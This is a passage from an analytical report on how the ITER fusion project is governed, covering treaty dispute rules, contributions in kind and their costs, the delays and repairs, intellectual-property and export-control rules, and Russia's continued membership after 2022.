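No court automatically has the power to settle a disagreement between Members about these rules. Article 25 of the ITER Agreement sends disputes to consultation and then, if either side asks, to mediation by the Council's chair. The mediation meeting must begin within 30 days and end within another 60, and the mediator can only make a recommendation. Arbitration requires the agreement of both sides. Without that agreement, neither Russia nor the other Members could get a binding ruling on whether Russia was in material breach or whether its exclusion was unlawful.

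Lapenko is therefore right that political will matters. If Euratom and its allies shut Russia out in breach of the treaty, Russia might have no court in which to challenge them. But Euratom and its allies would have broken the agreement that holds China and India to their promises, and they would still need any parts that Russia had not delivered. The other Members have no lawful way to expel a Member that is keeping to the ITER Agreement.

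### The treaty cannot make a Member pay

The rules that protect a Member's seat do little to ensure that it contributes. Article 8 requires each Member to provide its agreed share in parts and cash, but no article imposes a fine, charges interest or suspends the vote of a Member that falls behind. Article 20 also excuses a Member from any transfer that its own export-control laws forbid, so some refusals do not breach the treaty.

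The negotiators' 2006 papers set out what should happen when a contribution fails. A Domestic Agency that has trouble producing a part must try to agree on a recovery plan with the Director-General. If they cannot agree, the agency must give the ITER Organization enough money to obtain the part and cover the administrative costs. When cash runs short, the Director-General may, with the Council's approval, ask the Members for advances on their contributions.

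These remedies work for a Member that is willing but unable to make a component. A government that refuses to supply it can also refuse to pay for its replacement, and advances help only if other Members have money to spare. The others cannot formally take over a defaulting Member's share without its consent, because changes to the cost shares need unanimity. They can volunteer extra money to cover what it owes, on terms that the Council approves.

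Current Members can pay late or pay less. The unions say missing cash led to the job cuts of 2026, and the treaty gave the Council no means of collecting it. A former Member would be even harder to pursue. It would owe parts and money for years after giving up its seat, but the Council would have no vote or contract of its own to withhold from it.

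## How do contributions in kind bind the members, and what do they cost?

The treaty gives the Council no way to collect what a Member owes, so ITER depends on Members wanting to deliver. Contributions in kind give them reasons to deliver. Each government spends most of its money at home, its companies learn to make reactor parts, and those parts are worth little unless the other Members finish theirs. The drawback is that seven purchasing agencies, each with its own budget and suppliers, have to build one very precise machine.

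### How a part becomes a contribution

The negotiators fixed the value of the parts before the members signed the treaty. The technical documents they agreed on, listed by the European Commission (2006), include cost estimates for each phase and set out how the members would divide the costs and the parts.

The ITER Organization values each package of parts in a currency created for the project, the ITER Unit of Account, rather than by members' bills, because the same component costs far more to make in one country than in another and exchange rates change over the decades. One unit equals $1,000 at January 1989 prices. The Director-General adjusts its value every year in line with European consumer prices, and the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) gives it as €2,082 for 2024.

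For each package, the Member's Domestic Agency signs a Procurement Arrangement with the ITER Organization. The seven agencies had signed 121 by the end of 2024. *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012) sets out the terms of one with the American agency. It covers two plasma-measuring instruments and the steel port structure that holds them, which also has to accommodate a European camera system. The package is worth 4,455 units, or about €9.3 million at the 2024 rate.

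The agency designs the equipment, hires suppliers, obtains any export licence and ships everything to the site. It can request part of the credit each time it reaches an agreed milestone, so credit builds up before the finished part arrives. If the ITER Organization does not respond within 45 days, the request counts as approved. If it refuses the request, the agency has 30 days to submit a recovery plan. The agency bears the risk of loss or damage until delivery. The ITER Organization takes ownership once the equipment has passed a preliminary acceptance test.

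The agency must also repair or replace anything with a hidden manufacturing fault, but only for two years or until the machine's first plasma, whichever comes sooner. ITER will not run before 2034, so on these terms the warranty on equipment accepted in the 2020s will expire before the machine starts.

The arrangement has no clause on cost overruns, but because the credit is fixed, the Member pays for them. The agency earns 4,455 units whether the equipment costs it €5 million or €30 million. The parties can adjust the credit if the design changes, but not if wages rise or a supplier goes bankrupt. This gives each agency a reason to buy cheaply and saves the Members from arguing over one another's invoices.

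Contributing in kind also leaves every Member with an open-ended bill. The negotiators valued a one-eleventh share of construction at about 325,000 units, or roughly €680 million at the 2024 rate. By early 2014 the US Department of Energy expected the American share to cost $4.0 billion to $6.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER*. At the exchange rate of the time, that was four to seven times the agreed value.

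An agency that cannot deliver at all must pay for a replacement, as the negotiators agreed in 2006. But the arrangement sets no penalty for late delivery, although a delay may cost the other Members a great deal.

### Parts and cash in the accounts

Members build about 90% of the machine in kind, but the ITER Organization's accounts give a different impression. The table below uses the contributions recorded in its *Staffing and Financial Data* and converts credits for parts at the 2024 rate.

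| Member | Credit for parts, to end of 2024 (units) | Credit in 2024 euros | Cash paid, to end of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euratom | 656,887 | €1,368m | €2,361m |
| China | 190,038 | €396m | €505m |
| India | 184,840 | €385m | €496m |
| Japan | 357,598 | €745m | €441m |
| South Korea | 174,171 | €363m | €493m |
| Russia | 132,995 | €277m | €475m |
| United States | 110,427 | €230m | €581m |
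| Total | 1,806,956 | €3,762m | €5,351m |

On these figures, the Members have paid more in cash than they have earned in credit for parts. This is partly because many packages are unfinished, and partly because the accounts value parts at the negotiators' old estimates, adjusted only for consumer prices, while the cash pays current bills for staff and assembly. The credits are therefore very weak evidence of what governments paid for the parts. The 90% figure fairly describes who makes the machine, but it is a poor guide to how much money passes through the ITER Organization.

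A Member with low credit has not necessarily defaulted, since some packages are due much later than others. Japan's figure is high because the 2005 deal over the site gave Japanese industry about a fifth of the work.

### One set of magnets, six suppliers

The toroidal field coils are the D-shaped magnets that surround the plasma chamber. The machine needs eighteen, and the Members made a nineteenth as a spare. Each is 17 metres tall and weighs about 360 tonnes.

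Manufacturing the coils starts with superconducting niobium-tin wire. Factories twist the wire into cable and enclose it in a steel jacket to make conductor. Six Members supplied the conductor: Japan made 25%, Europe and South Korea 20.2% each, Russia 19.3%, the United States 7.8% and China 7.5%. European companies then wound ten of the coils and Japanese companies nine. Japan also made the heavy steel structures for all nineteen, including those wound in Europe. The last coil reached the site by December 2023.

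China supplied the supports that hold the magnets and is supplying the feeders that connect them to the plant. South Korea made the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the magnets. India made none of the conductor for these coils but built the cryostat, a steel chamber 29 metres wide that encloses the whole machine.

Members divide the work on other components in similar ways. The Korean and European sectors of the vacuum vessel contain Indian shielding blocks and have Russian ports at the top. The central solenoid, the magnet in the middle of the ring, consists of American modules wound from Japanese conductor.

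A company building the reactor for itself would probably have chosen fewer suppliers, since every additional factory has to prove that its product meets the specification. The ITER Organization says the work was divided to prepare each Member's industry for the prototype power reactor. This applies especially to the magnets, because any country that wants to build its own tokamak power station will need superconducting coils. A Member that had never made conductor might have to buy it from a competitor. Splitting the large conductor order also made the project less dependent on any one factory.

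### Why the arrangement may hold rivals together

Contributions in kind create domestic support for ITER because members spend the money at home. The American agency has awarded more than 1,000 contracts, in 46 states and the District of Columbia. Japan has also signed more than 1,000, Russia 800, Europe 725 and South Korea over 300. A politician who cuts the ITER budget may therefore be cutting orders for a local company. A cash contribution of the same size would have fewer defenders because it would be spent in France.

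A further reason comes from the economist Oliver Williamson, who in 1983 described how parties that cannot rely on a court can make their promises credible. Each stakes something it would lose by breaking its word. He called these stakes hostages. In ITER, the stake is the money a Member has already spent on specialised parts, which have almost no other use.

Suppose each of the seven Members values a finished reactor at €3 billion and must spend €2 billion on the parts it supplies. At the start, taking part is worth €1 billion to each Member. Halfway through, each has spent €1 billion that it cannot recover and has €1 billion left to spend. The finished reactor is still worth €3 billion to each Member, so carrying on is now worth €2 billion. Every Member therefore has a stronger reason to stay than it had at the start, even though the value of the reactor hasn't changed.

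The same dependence allows what economists call hold-up, in which one party waits until the others have invested and then demands better terms. If one Member in this example refuses to deliver its parts at the halfway point, the other six risk losing €2 billion each. It could demand up to €12 billion, or political concessions, in return for delivering. But it would also lose €2 billion if the project collapsed, and the other six could make the same threat. The threat is most credible from a Member that has stopped caring about the reactor or that gains by harming the others.

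The ITER Organization's *2017 ITER Financial Report* warns that if one Member falls short, the rest could suffer "a devastating cascade effect" of delays and extra costs. It does not suggest that any Member would exploit this risk.

### Where the hostage analogy fails

An ITER part gives its maker leverage only until delivery, when it becomes the ITER Organization's property. In this it differs from a hostage, which stays at risk until its owner has kept the whole promise. All six suppliers of the toroidal field conductor have delivered it, so none of them can withhold it now. Only Members whose packages come late still have leverage. At the end of 2024, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States had earned little or no credit for the main systems of the tritium plant, which the reactor needs for its most important experiments.

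Spending at home makes a contribution easier to defend, but it also lets a Member keep much of the benefit if it leaves. Its engineers keep their skills, its factories keep their equipment, and its workers have already received their wages.

The other Members can also sometimes replace a missing part. South Korea built two sectors of the vacuum vessel as its contribution in kind and two more under a contract with the ITER Organization. Europe is responsible for five of the six poloidal field coils, the large horizontal magnets, but one of those five came from China. A Member that refuses to deliver can therefore impose only the cost and delay of finding another supplier, though both are large for a component that takes years to make.

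The analogy's biggest weakness is that governments do not weigh gains and losses the way firms do in Williamson's theory. A legislature that cuts this year's science budget saves money immediately, while the damage to the reactor may not appear until other politicians are in office. This problem affects cash contributions as well as parts.

No Member has left since the treaty came into force, as we would expect if the hostage argument were right. But the treaty also requires a Member that leaves to pay its full share of the construction cost, so it is hard to tell how much the Members have stayed because of the way they share out the work.

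### What the 2013 assessment found

The treaty requires a management assessment every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the third in 2013. It found that the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies worked largely independently and did not recognise that success depended on working together, according to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*. *Turmoil at ITER continues*, also in Physics Today, quotes the assessment's summary as warning that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control".

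The Council restricted the report to a small group of senior managers and Council members, but the summary leaked to the New Yorker. Science (2014) quoted an explanation for the restriction, which was that outsiders unfamiliar with the ITER Agreement might take the project for a major failure.

The assessors made 11 recommendations. According to the American group Fusion Power Associates, they wanted a new Director-General, fewer senior managers, a realistic schedule, less bureaucracy and a stronger culture of nuclear safety. They also called for better systems engineering, which makes separately designed parts work together. According to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014), the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation. The reforms covered the agencies and the Council itself as well as the central staff.

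Consultants from Ernst & Young told the European Parliament that Fusion for Energy, Europe's agency, had not been fit to operate when it became autonomous in 2007, and called its decision-making "cumbersome" (Research Professional News, *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report*, 2013). Its director resigned in November 2014, and Pietro Barabaschi, who now heads the ITER Organization, took over as acting director (Fusion for Energy, *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*).

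The new Director-General, Bernard Bigot, took the job on condition that he had full authority over the project. He wrote in *Nuclear physics* that the agencies would stay legally separate but work on an equal footing with his departments. Their managers would meet at least once a month on a new executive board. He also insisted on hiring for experience ahead of nationality.

These reforms addressed the problem the assessors had identified, but they did not put the agencies' budgets under Bigot's control. Integration was still unfinished when Barabaschi succeeded him. The ITER Organization's *2022 Financial Report* lists a "more integrated project team" among the new management's goals and says agency staff should be able to move to the site more easily.

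### Defects in the vacuum vessel and thermal shield

The vacuum vessel is the reactor's first safety barrier, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) explains. Its nine sectors have to meet closely enough for welders to join them. In May 2022 the assembly crew lowered the first completed module into the pit. Engineers already knew that the sectors' edges deviated from the design, and now concluded that welding them in place would be too difficult. The crew had to remove the module for repair.

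The fault was at the joints between sectors. Korean sectors 6, 7 and 8 and Europe's sector 5 all needed repairs, according to slides by Alain Becoulet of the ITER Organization, so the problem was not simply a mismatch between Korean and European work. Two manufacturers had trouble with the same component, which suggests that it was exceptionally hard to make.

The thermal shield had a different fault, in that its cooling pipes leaked because chloride had corroded the metal under stress. Abreu and Pitts say the leaks would have made the fully assembled machine inoperable. Workers replaced the corroded pipes, machined two millimetres off the panels and polished the surface as a substitute for the original silver coating. The shields attached to the cryostat had the same problem, and crews could no longer reach some of them. They are abandoning the old pipes there and adding new ones. As a precaution,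 the ITER Organization ordered at least three new sectors of the shield around the vessel.

The repairs interrupted the assembly of vessel modules for nearly two years. No repaired module entered the pit until April 2025, almost three years after the first attempt. Assembling a module took 18 months in 2021, but one of the modules installed in 2025 took only six and a half months, which suggests that inexperience caused part of the earlier delay.

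### Baseline 2024 and its new dates

In June 2024 Barabaschi proposed Baseline 2024 to replace the 2016 plan. The old plan called for a brief test with hydrogen in 2025, at less than 1% of the machine's full current, followed by years of further assembly. The new plan drops the test and starts with a more complete machine. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the dates.

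| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First operation | 2025 (brief test) | 2034 (research) |
| Deuterium fusion | About 2035 | 2035 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |

The four-year delay to deuterium-tritium operation is a better measure of the loss than the nine-year delay to first operation that made the headlines, because the test planned for 2025 had little scientific value. Abreu and Pitts give 2044 as the target for the tenfold energy gain. The treaty expires about two years before then unless the Members extend it.

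The plan also changes the metal facing the plasma from beryllium to tungsten, which is more relevant to future power reactors. It adds heating equipment and tests of some magnets before installation. These changes should reduce the risk of another expensive surprise, though some add work.

The Council endorsed the overall approach in November 2024 "without prejudice to the domestic process of approval by the Members", which left each government free to decide on the money separately. The Council has not announced new dates since.

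The ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of schedule and had spent less than planned in 2024 and 2025. It based this on two indices, both above 1.0 for the two years, which compare the value of completed work with the plan and with actual spending. Becoulet's figures for 2024 were 1.14 for cost but 0.99 for schedule, so the lead, now almost six months, was probably small at first.

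### Why nobody can give a total cost

Barabaschi put the additional cost to the ITER Organization at €5 billion, a figure the Members were still reviewing, according to the ITER Organization. He declined to give a total for the project because of the "complexity" of contributions in kind, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. A total is hard to calculate because the seven agencies spend in different currencies and the common unit records only agreed values.

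ITER's published cost estimates have risen steeply. The design approved in 2001 was supposed to cost €5 billion. By 2010 the figure was around €15 billion, and Science's *Panel backs ITER fusion project's new schedule, but balks at cost* (2016) called ITER a roughly $20 billion project. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, up by €4.2 billion.

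If the other Members' costs were in proportion to Europe's, the whole project would cost about €57 billion. The same calculation from the 2014 American estimate gives $44 billion to $72 billion. Both probably overstate the total, because manufacturing is expensive in Europe and the United States, and components made in China or India may have cost much less. Even so, they show that figures in the common unit leave out most of the real expense.

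### How much of the delay comes from sharing?

The ITER Organization blames the delay since 2016 on the pandemic, the difficulty of first-of-a-kind components, quality problems and optimistic planning. It does not say how many years each caused, and it does not list the division of work among seven Members as a separate cause. Barabaschi admitted that managers could have better foreseen some of the manufacturing and assembly problems, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*.

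The pandemic cannot explain the earlier delays, because managers had moved the first plasma to 2019, then to 2020 and, in 2016, to 2025 before Covid-19 existed. The best evidence on those delays points to the project's structure. The 2013 assessment found that the central organisation and the agencies were working separately, and American auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that problems elsewhere in the project could disrupt one agency's plans. The US agency followed most good practices in estimating its costs, but it could not set a reliable budget and schedule, partly because the international schedule was unreliable.

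Shared funding also encouraged optimistic scheduling. In 2016 an independent panel judged the 2025 date feasible with another €4.6 billion, but thought that was more than the Members would pay. The Council adopted the date that year and told managers to keep to the schedule within the Members' budgets. A single government can also promise more than it pays for, but ITER needed seven governments with different budget cycles to agree on the money.

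After 2016, engineering problems and the pandemic explain more of the delay. Covid-19 closed factories, held up shipping and made inspections harder. By October 2020, well before the repairs stopped assembly, the ITER Organization was publicly saying it would miss the 2025 date. The repairs then caused nearly two years of delay. This overlapped with other delays, including a hold that the French nuclear regulator placed on assembly in early 2022 over radiation shielding, so subtracting the repair delay from the four-year total would be misleading.

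Sharing the work among Members did not obviously cause the defects, since one Member supplied the whole thermal shield and both makers of the vessel struggled with its shape. But sharing the work may have made the defects harder to catch, because the ITER Organization supervises most manufacturers through a Domestic Agency instead of hiring them directly. No published comparison shows whether a single buyer would have found them sooner.

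Projects with one owner can also run late. The United States built the National Ignition Facility, a laser-fusion laboratory, without partners, and it opened in 2009, years behind schedule and at about three times its original cost estimate. Some of ITER's delay would therefore have occurred under any form of ownership.

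## Who owns the knowledge, and how is sensitive technology protected?

The Members are paying mostly for knowledge. Anyone will be able to read the physics results, but the engineering is harder to share. Companies can sell what they know about joining superconducting cable or purifying tritium, and some of that knowledge is also useful to weapons designers. The negotiators had to write rules under which manufacturers would use their best methods in the reactor without giving them away to competitors in the other six Members.

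Article 10 of the ITER Agreement commits the Members and the ITER Organization to the "widest appropriate dissemination" of the knowledge they produce in carrying out the treaty, on equal terms for every Member. An annex on intellectual property sets out who owns that knowledge and who may use it. The annex is part of the treaty and is as hard to amend as the rest of it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) contains the full text of the article and the annex.

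The rules depend on where the knowledge came from. Generated intellectual property is what a Member, a supplier or the ITER Organization produces in carrying out the ITER Agreement. Background intellectual property is what its owner already had when the Agreement came into force in October 2007, or has developed outside the project since. If a company invents a process for hospital scanners in 2020 and uses it in an ITER magnet in 2021, the process is background. Both kinds can include patents and trade secrets, but a trade secret counts only if its owner has documented it and kept it confidential.

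### New inventions belong to whoever makes them

A Member, its Domestic Agency or a supplier that invents something while working on ITER can own the invention and patent it in any country. National law and the contract determine which of them owns it. The model contract of Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, includes an option for the agency and the supplier to own inventions jointly. The ITER Organization owns whatever its staff invent, including staff seconded from a Member.

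The other Members get a free licence to use the invention in publicly funded fusion research. The licence is irrevocable, so a government cannot cancel it after a quarrel. It is also non-exclusive, so the owner can still use the invention and sell licences to others. Each Member can pass the right on to organisations in its own territory for publicly funded work.

A Member that wants to use the invention for commercial fusion is also entitled to a licence, but may have to pay for it. The terms must be at least as good as those the owner gives anyone else, at home or abroad. Outside fusion, the annex only encourages owners to make deals. For example, the owner of a better superconducting joint could keep the market for hospital scanners to itself, even though the joint might earn far more there than in reactors.

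The commercial rule prevents discrimination better than it prevents high prices. It compares one buyer's terms with another's, so it does little if the owner charges everyone too much or has not yet sold a licence to anyone. A Member that objects cannot get a binding ruling unless the other side agrees to arbitration.

Many of the project's inventions are modest. For example, Hyun-Kook Shin of South Korea's Domestic Agency designed a clamp for assembling electrical converters, which allowed one person to do a job that had taken three. The clamp is now patented, and other Members can obtain the rights to it. According to the ITER Organization, such licences are nearly always free.

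### Old knowledge stays with its owner

Suppliers bring a great deal of background intellectual property to ITER, and they keep ownership of it. If it is not secret, for example because a patent has disclosed it, the other Members get a free licence to use it for publicly funded fusion research. The licence covers only knowledge that ITER needs, and Members can pass it on only to research institutes and universities.

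Trade secrets have stronger protection. The ITER Organization gets a free licence to use the secrets built into a part if it needs them to build, run, maintain or repair the machine. It must keep them confidential and pay damages if it misuses them. The other Members get no free licence, but for their public research programmes, the supplying Member must use its "best efforts" either to license the secret to them commercially or to sell them the same part, on terms no worse than other customers get.

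David Campbell, the first chair of the ITER Organization's Intellectual Property Board, said the organization needs access because a crew may have to know how a company made a component in order to maintain it decades later. He told Arnoux (2011), in *Safeguarding ITER inventions*, that background knowledge was a more delicate matter than new inventions, and that the system had to create trust with industry.

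These rules give a supplier a reason to pass off new work as old, and companies in an AI safety body would face the same temptation. To prevent this, ITER makes suppliers declare their background knowledge before they get the contract. Bidders must sign a form, ITER's *Declaration of Background Intellectual Property* (2024), even if they have nothing to list. Signing it discloses the knowledge without transferring ownership. According to *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (Grammatico, 2013), a presentation by one of the organization's legal advisers, a supplier can change its declaration later only with a justification that the ITER Organization accepts, and cannot announce halfway through the work that its reports contain trade secrets.

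The treaty binds governments, so each Member has to pass these duties on through its contracts. The US government did this by attaching the entire text as an appendix, the *Annex of Information and Intellectual Property*, to the contract for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which manages the American contribution.

### An example: one magnet part, two kinds of knowledge

Suppose a Japanese company delivers a part for one of ITER's magnets. The company has used a secret heat treatment since 1995, and the ITER Organization needs to know about it to repair the part. While working on the ITER contract, the company invents and patents a new kind of joint. The treatment is background intellectual property and the joint is generated intellectual property.

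| Who wants to use it | Secret heat treatment | New joint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ITER Organization, to repair the part | Free, in confidence | Free |
| A public laboratory in another Member, for fusion research | No free licence; Japan must use its best efforts to arrange a paid licence or a sale of finished parts | Free |
| A company in another Member, for a fusion power station | Japan must use its best efforts to make the part available on reasonable terms, or to arrange a licence | Licence on terms no worse than others get |
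| A company in another Member, for hospital scanners | Only if the owner agrees | Only if the owner agrees |
| A company outside the Members | Only if the owner agrees | Only if the owner agrees, under rules that the Council adopts unanimously |

China, Euratom, India, South Korea, Russia and the United States all have the same rights to the joint. A Chinese or American public laboratory could build it into an experimental tokamak without paying, but could not demand the details of the heat treatment. If the joint works well only in treated metal, the laboratory might still have to buy the parts from Japan, so the company could keep much of the value of an invention it has to share.

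Contributions in kind make this protection practical, because Japan can deliver a working part without teaching anyone else how to make it. But Members also learn less from one another than the phrase "widest appropriate dissemination" suggests.

### Outsiders and former Members

The Council can adopt most of its rules on intellectual property by weighted vote, but rules on licensing to companies outside the Members require unanimity, so any one Member can block a more generous policy. These licensing rules cover everything the ITER Organization licenses and the Members' generated intellectual property. Suppliers can still license their own background knowledge to outsiders, subject to export law. The limits on outside licensing affect Britain, which has several fusion companies but is outside Euratom. Science|Business reported in May 2024 that companies based wholly in the UK would not receive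 all of ITER's knowledge.

A Member that withdraws keeps the licences it already has, and the others keep theirs to its inventions, so neither side can use past inventions as leverage when negotiating its departure. The annex gives licences to "Members", which suggests that a former Member has no claim to what the others invent after it leaves, although the Council may settle questions that the annex leaves open.

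This gives Members a reason to stay until the reactor runs. A country that left during construction would keep its rights to the manufacturing inventions made by then, but would probably lose access to much of the engineering knowledge that comes from operating the machine. It could still read the main scientific results, because Article 10 requires the ITER Organization to publish them or make them widely available after allowing time for patent applications.

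### Peaceful use and national export controls

Article 20 allows the Members to use materials, equipment and technology from ITER only for peaceful purposes, and forbids them to transfer any of these to a third party for nuclear weapons or other non-peaceful uses. It exempts anything a Member developed independently. This mattered to the negotiating governments because China, India, Russia, the United States and France all have nuclear weapons, and their weapons laboratories already knew a good deal about deuterium and tritium.

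The article requires "appropriate measures", consultation among the Members and a Council policy on non-proliferation, but it provides for no inspections or penalties. A breach inside a military laboratory could easily go unnoticed, so controlling which technology leaves a country is the more dependable safeguard.

National governments still control which sensitive technology they share. Under the fifth paragraph of Article 20, the treaty does not require a Member to transfer anything if doing so would break its own export-control or related laws. This exception also limits the licences in the annex. A Russian laboratory might have the right to use an American invention and still not receive the drawings if the US government refused to release them. A refusal would matter more for unpublished production methods than for a patented invention, because the patent already describes how the invention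 works.

The United States would probably not have signed a technology treaty with Russia and China without this paragraph. But the exemption is very broad, because each government writes its own export laws and can tighten them at any time without consulting the others. The paragraph covers only transfers of materials, equipment and technology, so a Member that bans the export of a component it had promised would still have to pay its share of the cost.

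### What the export-control group does

In June 2008, the Council set up a working group on export control, peaceful uses and non-proliferation, according to ITER's *The challenge of export control*. Its chair, the former US official Michael Roberts, told Degitz he had been known as an honest broker in fusion exchanges with the Soviet Union, though each side had to uphold its own national interests.

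About twenty people from the governments, Domestic Agencies and export-control authorities of all seven Members attended the meetings. Their most immediate worry was that customs officers might stop a part on its way to France. Each country has its own list of controlled goods, so Akko Maas of the ITER Organization spent months in 2009 checking the reactor's components against every list, as ITER's *Anything to declare?* describes.

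In Washington in April 2009, the export control group finished drafting two policies for the Council, one on export control and one on peaceful uses (ITER, *Export Control Group meets in Washington*, 2009). By the time the group met in Tokyo, the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies had drafted lists of items that might need a licence, which the organization planned to harmonise (Maas, *Export Control Working Group meets in Tokyo*, 2010). In September 2011, officials from all seven Members reviewed those lists in Shenzhen, China. They also discussed how to handle sensitive documents and agreed to compare their security classifications (ITER, *Training days at the Chinese Domestic Agency*, 2011).

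The group does not issue or review licences. Maas (2013), in *Export Control*, stressed that it would not interfere with a Member's own procedures. The Domestic Agency or its supplier applies to its own government for a licence. For many purchases, the ITER Organization then provides an end-user certificate, in which it tells the exporting government who will use the goods and for what. By December 2013 it had issued 20 certificates and received about 6,000 documents in more than 100 submissions. Even then, far more information than controlled hardware was probably crossing borders.

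### Which parts of ITER are sensitive?

Most of the concern is about tritium, which weapons designers use to increase the power of nuclear bombs. The clearest public account covers only American law. Hollis and Maynard (2015), in *Export Control Requirements for Tritium Processing Design and R&D*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared research on ITER's fuel systems with the US control list. The entries they examined include:

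- plants that produce, recover, concentrate or handle tritium;
- refrigeration units that cool hydrogen or helium to 23 kelvin (−250 °C) or below and remove more than 150 watts of heat;
- systems that store or purify forms of hydrogen in metal hydrides;
- very cold distillation columns for separating forms of hydrogen, if they are at least 30 centimetres wide and 4 metres long;
- tritium itself, and mixtures with more than one part tritium to a thousand parts hydrogen.

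Hollis and Maynard concluded that most of the entries did not affect research, because they applied to shipments of equipment or material. Two entries did, because they controlled the know-how needed to develop or use such equipment. Los Alamos therefore held three export licences, covering the fuel cycle, a method of analysing hazards in the tritium plant, and the system that recovers unburnt fuel from the reactor's exhaust.

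All three licences covered the ITER Organization, its member nations and their technical representatives, so the US government had approved sending information about tritium processing to a group that included Russia and China. Each licence was for about ten years, and the last would have expired in March 2021 unless the government renewed it.

In October 2007 the US Department of Commerce put ITER's exhaust system in the catch-all category for goods that are not on the control list, which companies can usually export without a licence. But according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012), some Members' technical representatives had ties to institutions that the United States considered a proliferation concern, and extra rules applied to them. That may be why Los Alamos had a licence for the system anyway. Oak Ridge also told suppliers that published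 designs were not controlled, but that later refinements and production know-how might be.

None of these accounts mentions a government refusing a licence for an ITER part, or a formal dispute between Members over one. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened. The accounts come from the ITER Organization and two American laboratories. Governments seldom publicise refusals, and an agency that expects one may change the design or never apply. The most recent account dates from 2017, and since then the United States has tightened its controls on technology for China, and Western governments have greatly expanded their sanctions on Russia.

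The reactor may also produce sensitive technology of its own. The Council can propose such items for international control lists, but only by a unanimous vote.

### How much do the Members share in practice?

For years the formal system recorded very little. According to Takano (2016), in *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*, Domestic Agencies and suppliers are supposed to enter their background knowledge, inventions and licences in a central database, and specialists from every Member have met about once a year since 2009 to discuss it. The undated article about Shin's clamp gives the number of records as 33. The agencies have signed several thousand contracts, and although most produce no invention, so few records suggest that many suppliers were not reporting. Boeva (2018), in *Modernizing processes and practices*, an account of that year's meeting, noted significant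 advances in reporting but admitted that it was unclear how to record, evaluate and share inventions under such a demanding schedule.

Private companies had trouble getting information too. The negotiators wrote the annex when there was hardly any private fusion industry, but by 2024 investors had put billions of dollars into one. At the first workshop for these companies, in May 2024, David Kingham of the British company Tokamak Energy said that getting information from ITER had been "challenging" and had depended on personal contacts with its scientists. The ITER Organization said that many documents contained background knowledge that belonged to someone else, so staff had to assess them before release. It also said that there were more than a million documents and that they were poorly catalogued.

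The ITER Organization has since become much more open. It launched a programme for private companies in November 2024 and had shared more than 10,000 documents by April 2026, according to ITER's *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project*. That is about 1% of the estimated total, though companies ask for particular documents and would have no use for most of the rest. A company must be based in a Member country and sign a user agreement, and staff screen each document for export controls and intellectual property. Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* (2026) reports that Alain Becoulet of the ITER Organization said a Member should also nominate the company. It called the process "structured, but not frictionless" and advised smaller companies not to depend on it.

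Some material is now available to everyone. In late 2025 the ITER Organization released two sets of simulation software as open source, one for modelling plasmas and one for testing control systems. It owned the software but still needed the consent of everyone whose background knowledge was in it. It also publishes some internal technical reports that never went to a journal.

Private companies can also join some of the technical meetings where the Members coordinate their fusion research. By April 2026 only two companies, Commonwealth Fusion Systems of the United States and ENN of China, had completed the formalities. Scientists from competing companies in rival countries can therefore attend the same discussions.

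Delays contributed to this change. Laban Coblentz, the ITER Organization's head of communication, said its staff had expected to build the machine first and transfer the knowledge afterwards. With the main experiments now more than a decade away, companies that waited for the results would be too late. The workshops also gave the organization something to offer while its schedule slipped.

Document counts are a poor measure of how much anyone has learned, because they leave out what people and companies learn by doing the work. China was a minor player in fusion two decades ago and grew by working with other countries, including on ITER, according to the Deccan Herald. Jack Cohen of Commonwealth Fusion Systems said at the 2025 workshop that a large share of his company's spending went to ITER suppliers and that their experience made his job much easier, according to ITER's *We can go so much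 faster together*. Suppliers can use that experience for other customers without handing over trade secrets or ITER documents, so some of the most useful knowledge may be spreading through ordinary purchases.

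## How has Russia stayed in since the invasion of Ukraine?

Sanctions on Russia first affected ITER in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. The ITER Council had planned to meet in St Petersburg on 18 and 19 June. On 30 April the Director-General, Osamu Motojima, wrote to its members that he was "very much concerned" about the international tension and that the project "should remain neutral". Two weeks later ITER announced that the meeting would move to Cadarache. According to Physics World's *US sanctions on Russia hit ITER council*, American delegates would have had difficulty travelling to Russia. All seven delegations agreed to the move, including the Russian hosts, who were disappointed but accepted that they could not hold the meeting without the United States.

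Russia lost a meeting in 2014, but no votes or contracts. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a much harder test. Russia's seat was safe because the treaty has no clause for expelling a Member, but its deliveries were at risk. The EU could have used sanctions to stop Russian parts at the border, and the United States could have told its staff to avoid working with Russians. Both allowed work on ITER to continue.

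### What the EU's sanctions allow

The EU's main trade sanctions are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014 of 31 July 2014 concerning restrictive measures* (2014), which EU governments have expanded many times since the invasion. Among much else, it bans exports to Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Most of the bans that could affect ITER make exceptions for civil nuclear work.

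*The Role of Nuclear Activities for Civil Purposes*, by the lawyers Grigolli and Piacentini (2023), explains that the allowances take two forms. Under an exception, the ban does not apply, but a company must decide for itself whether its transaction qualifies, and it breaks the law if it is wrong. Under a derogation, the ban applies, but a national authority can issue a permit. This takes longer but removes most of the company's legal risk. The main rules in 2023 were as follows.

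| Articles | What they ban | What civil nuclear work needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2a | Exports of dual-use goods and advanced technology to Russia | A permit |
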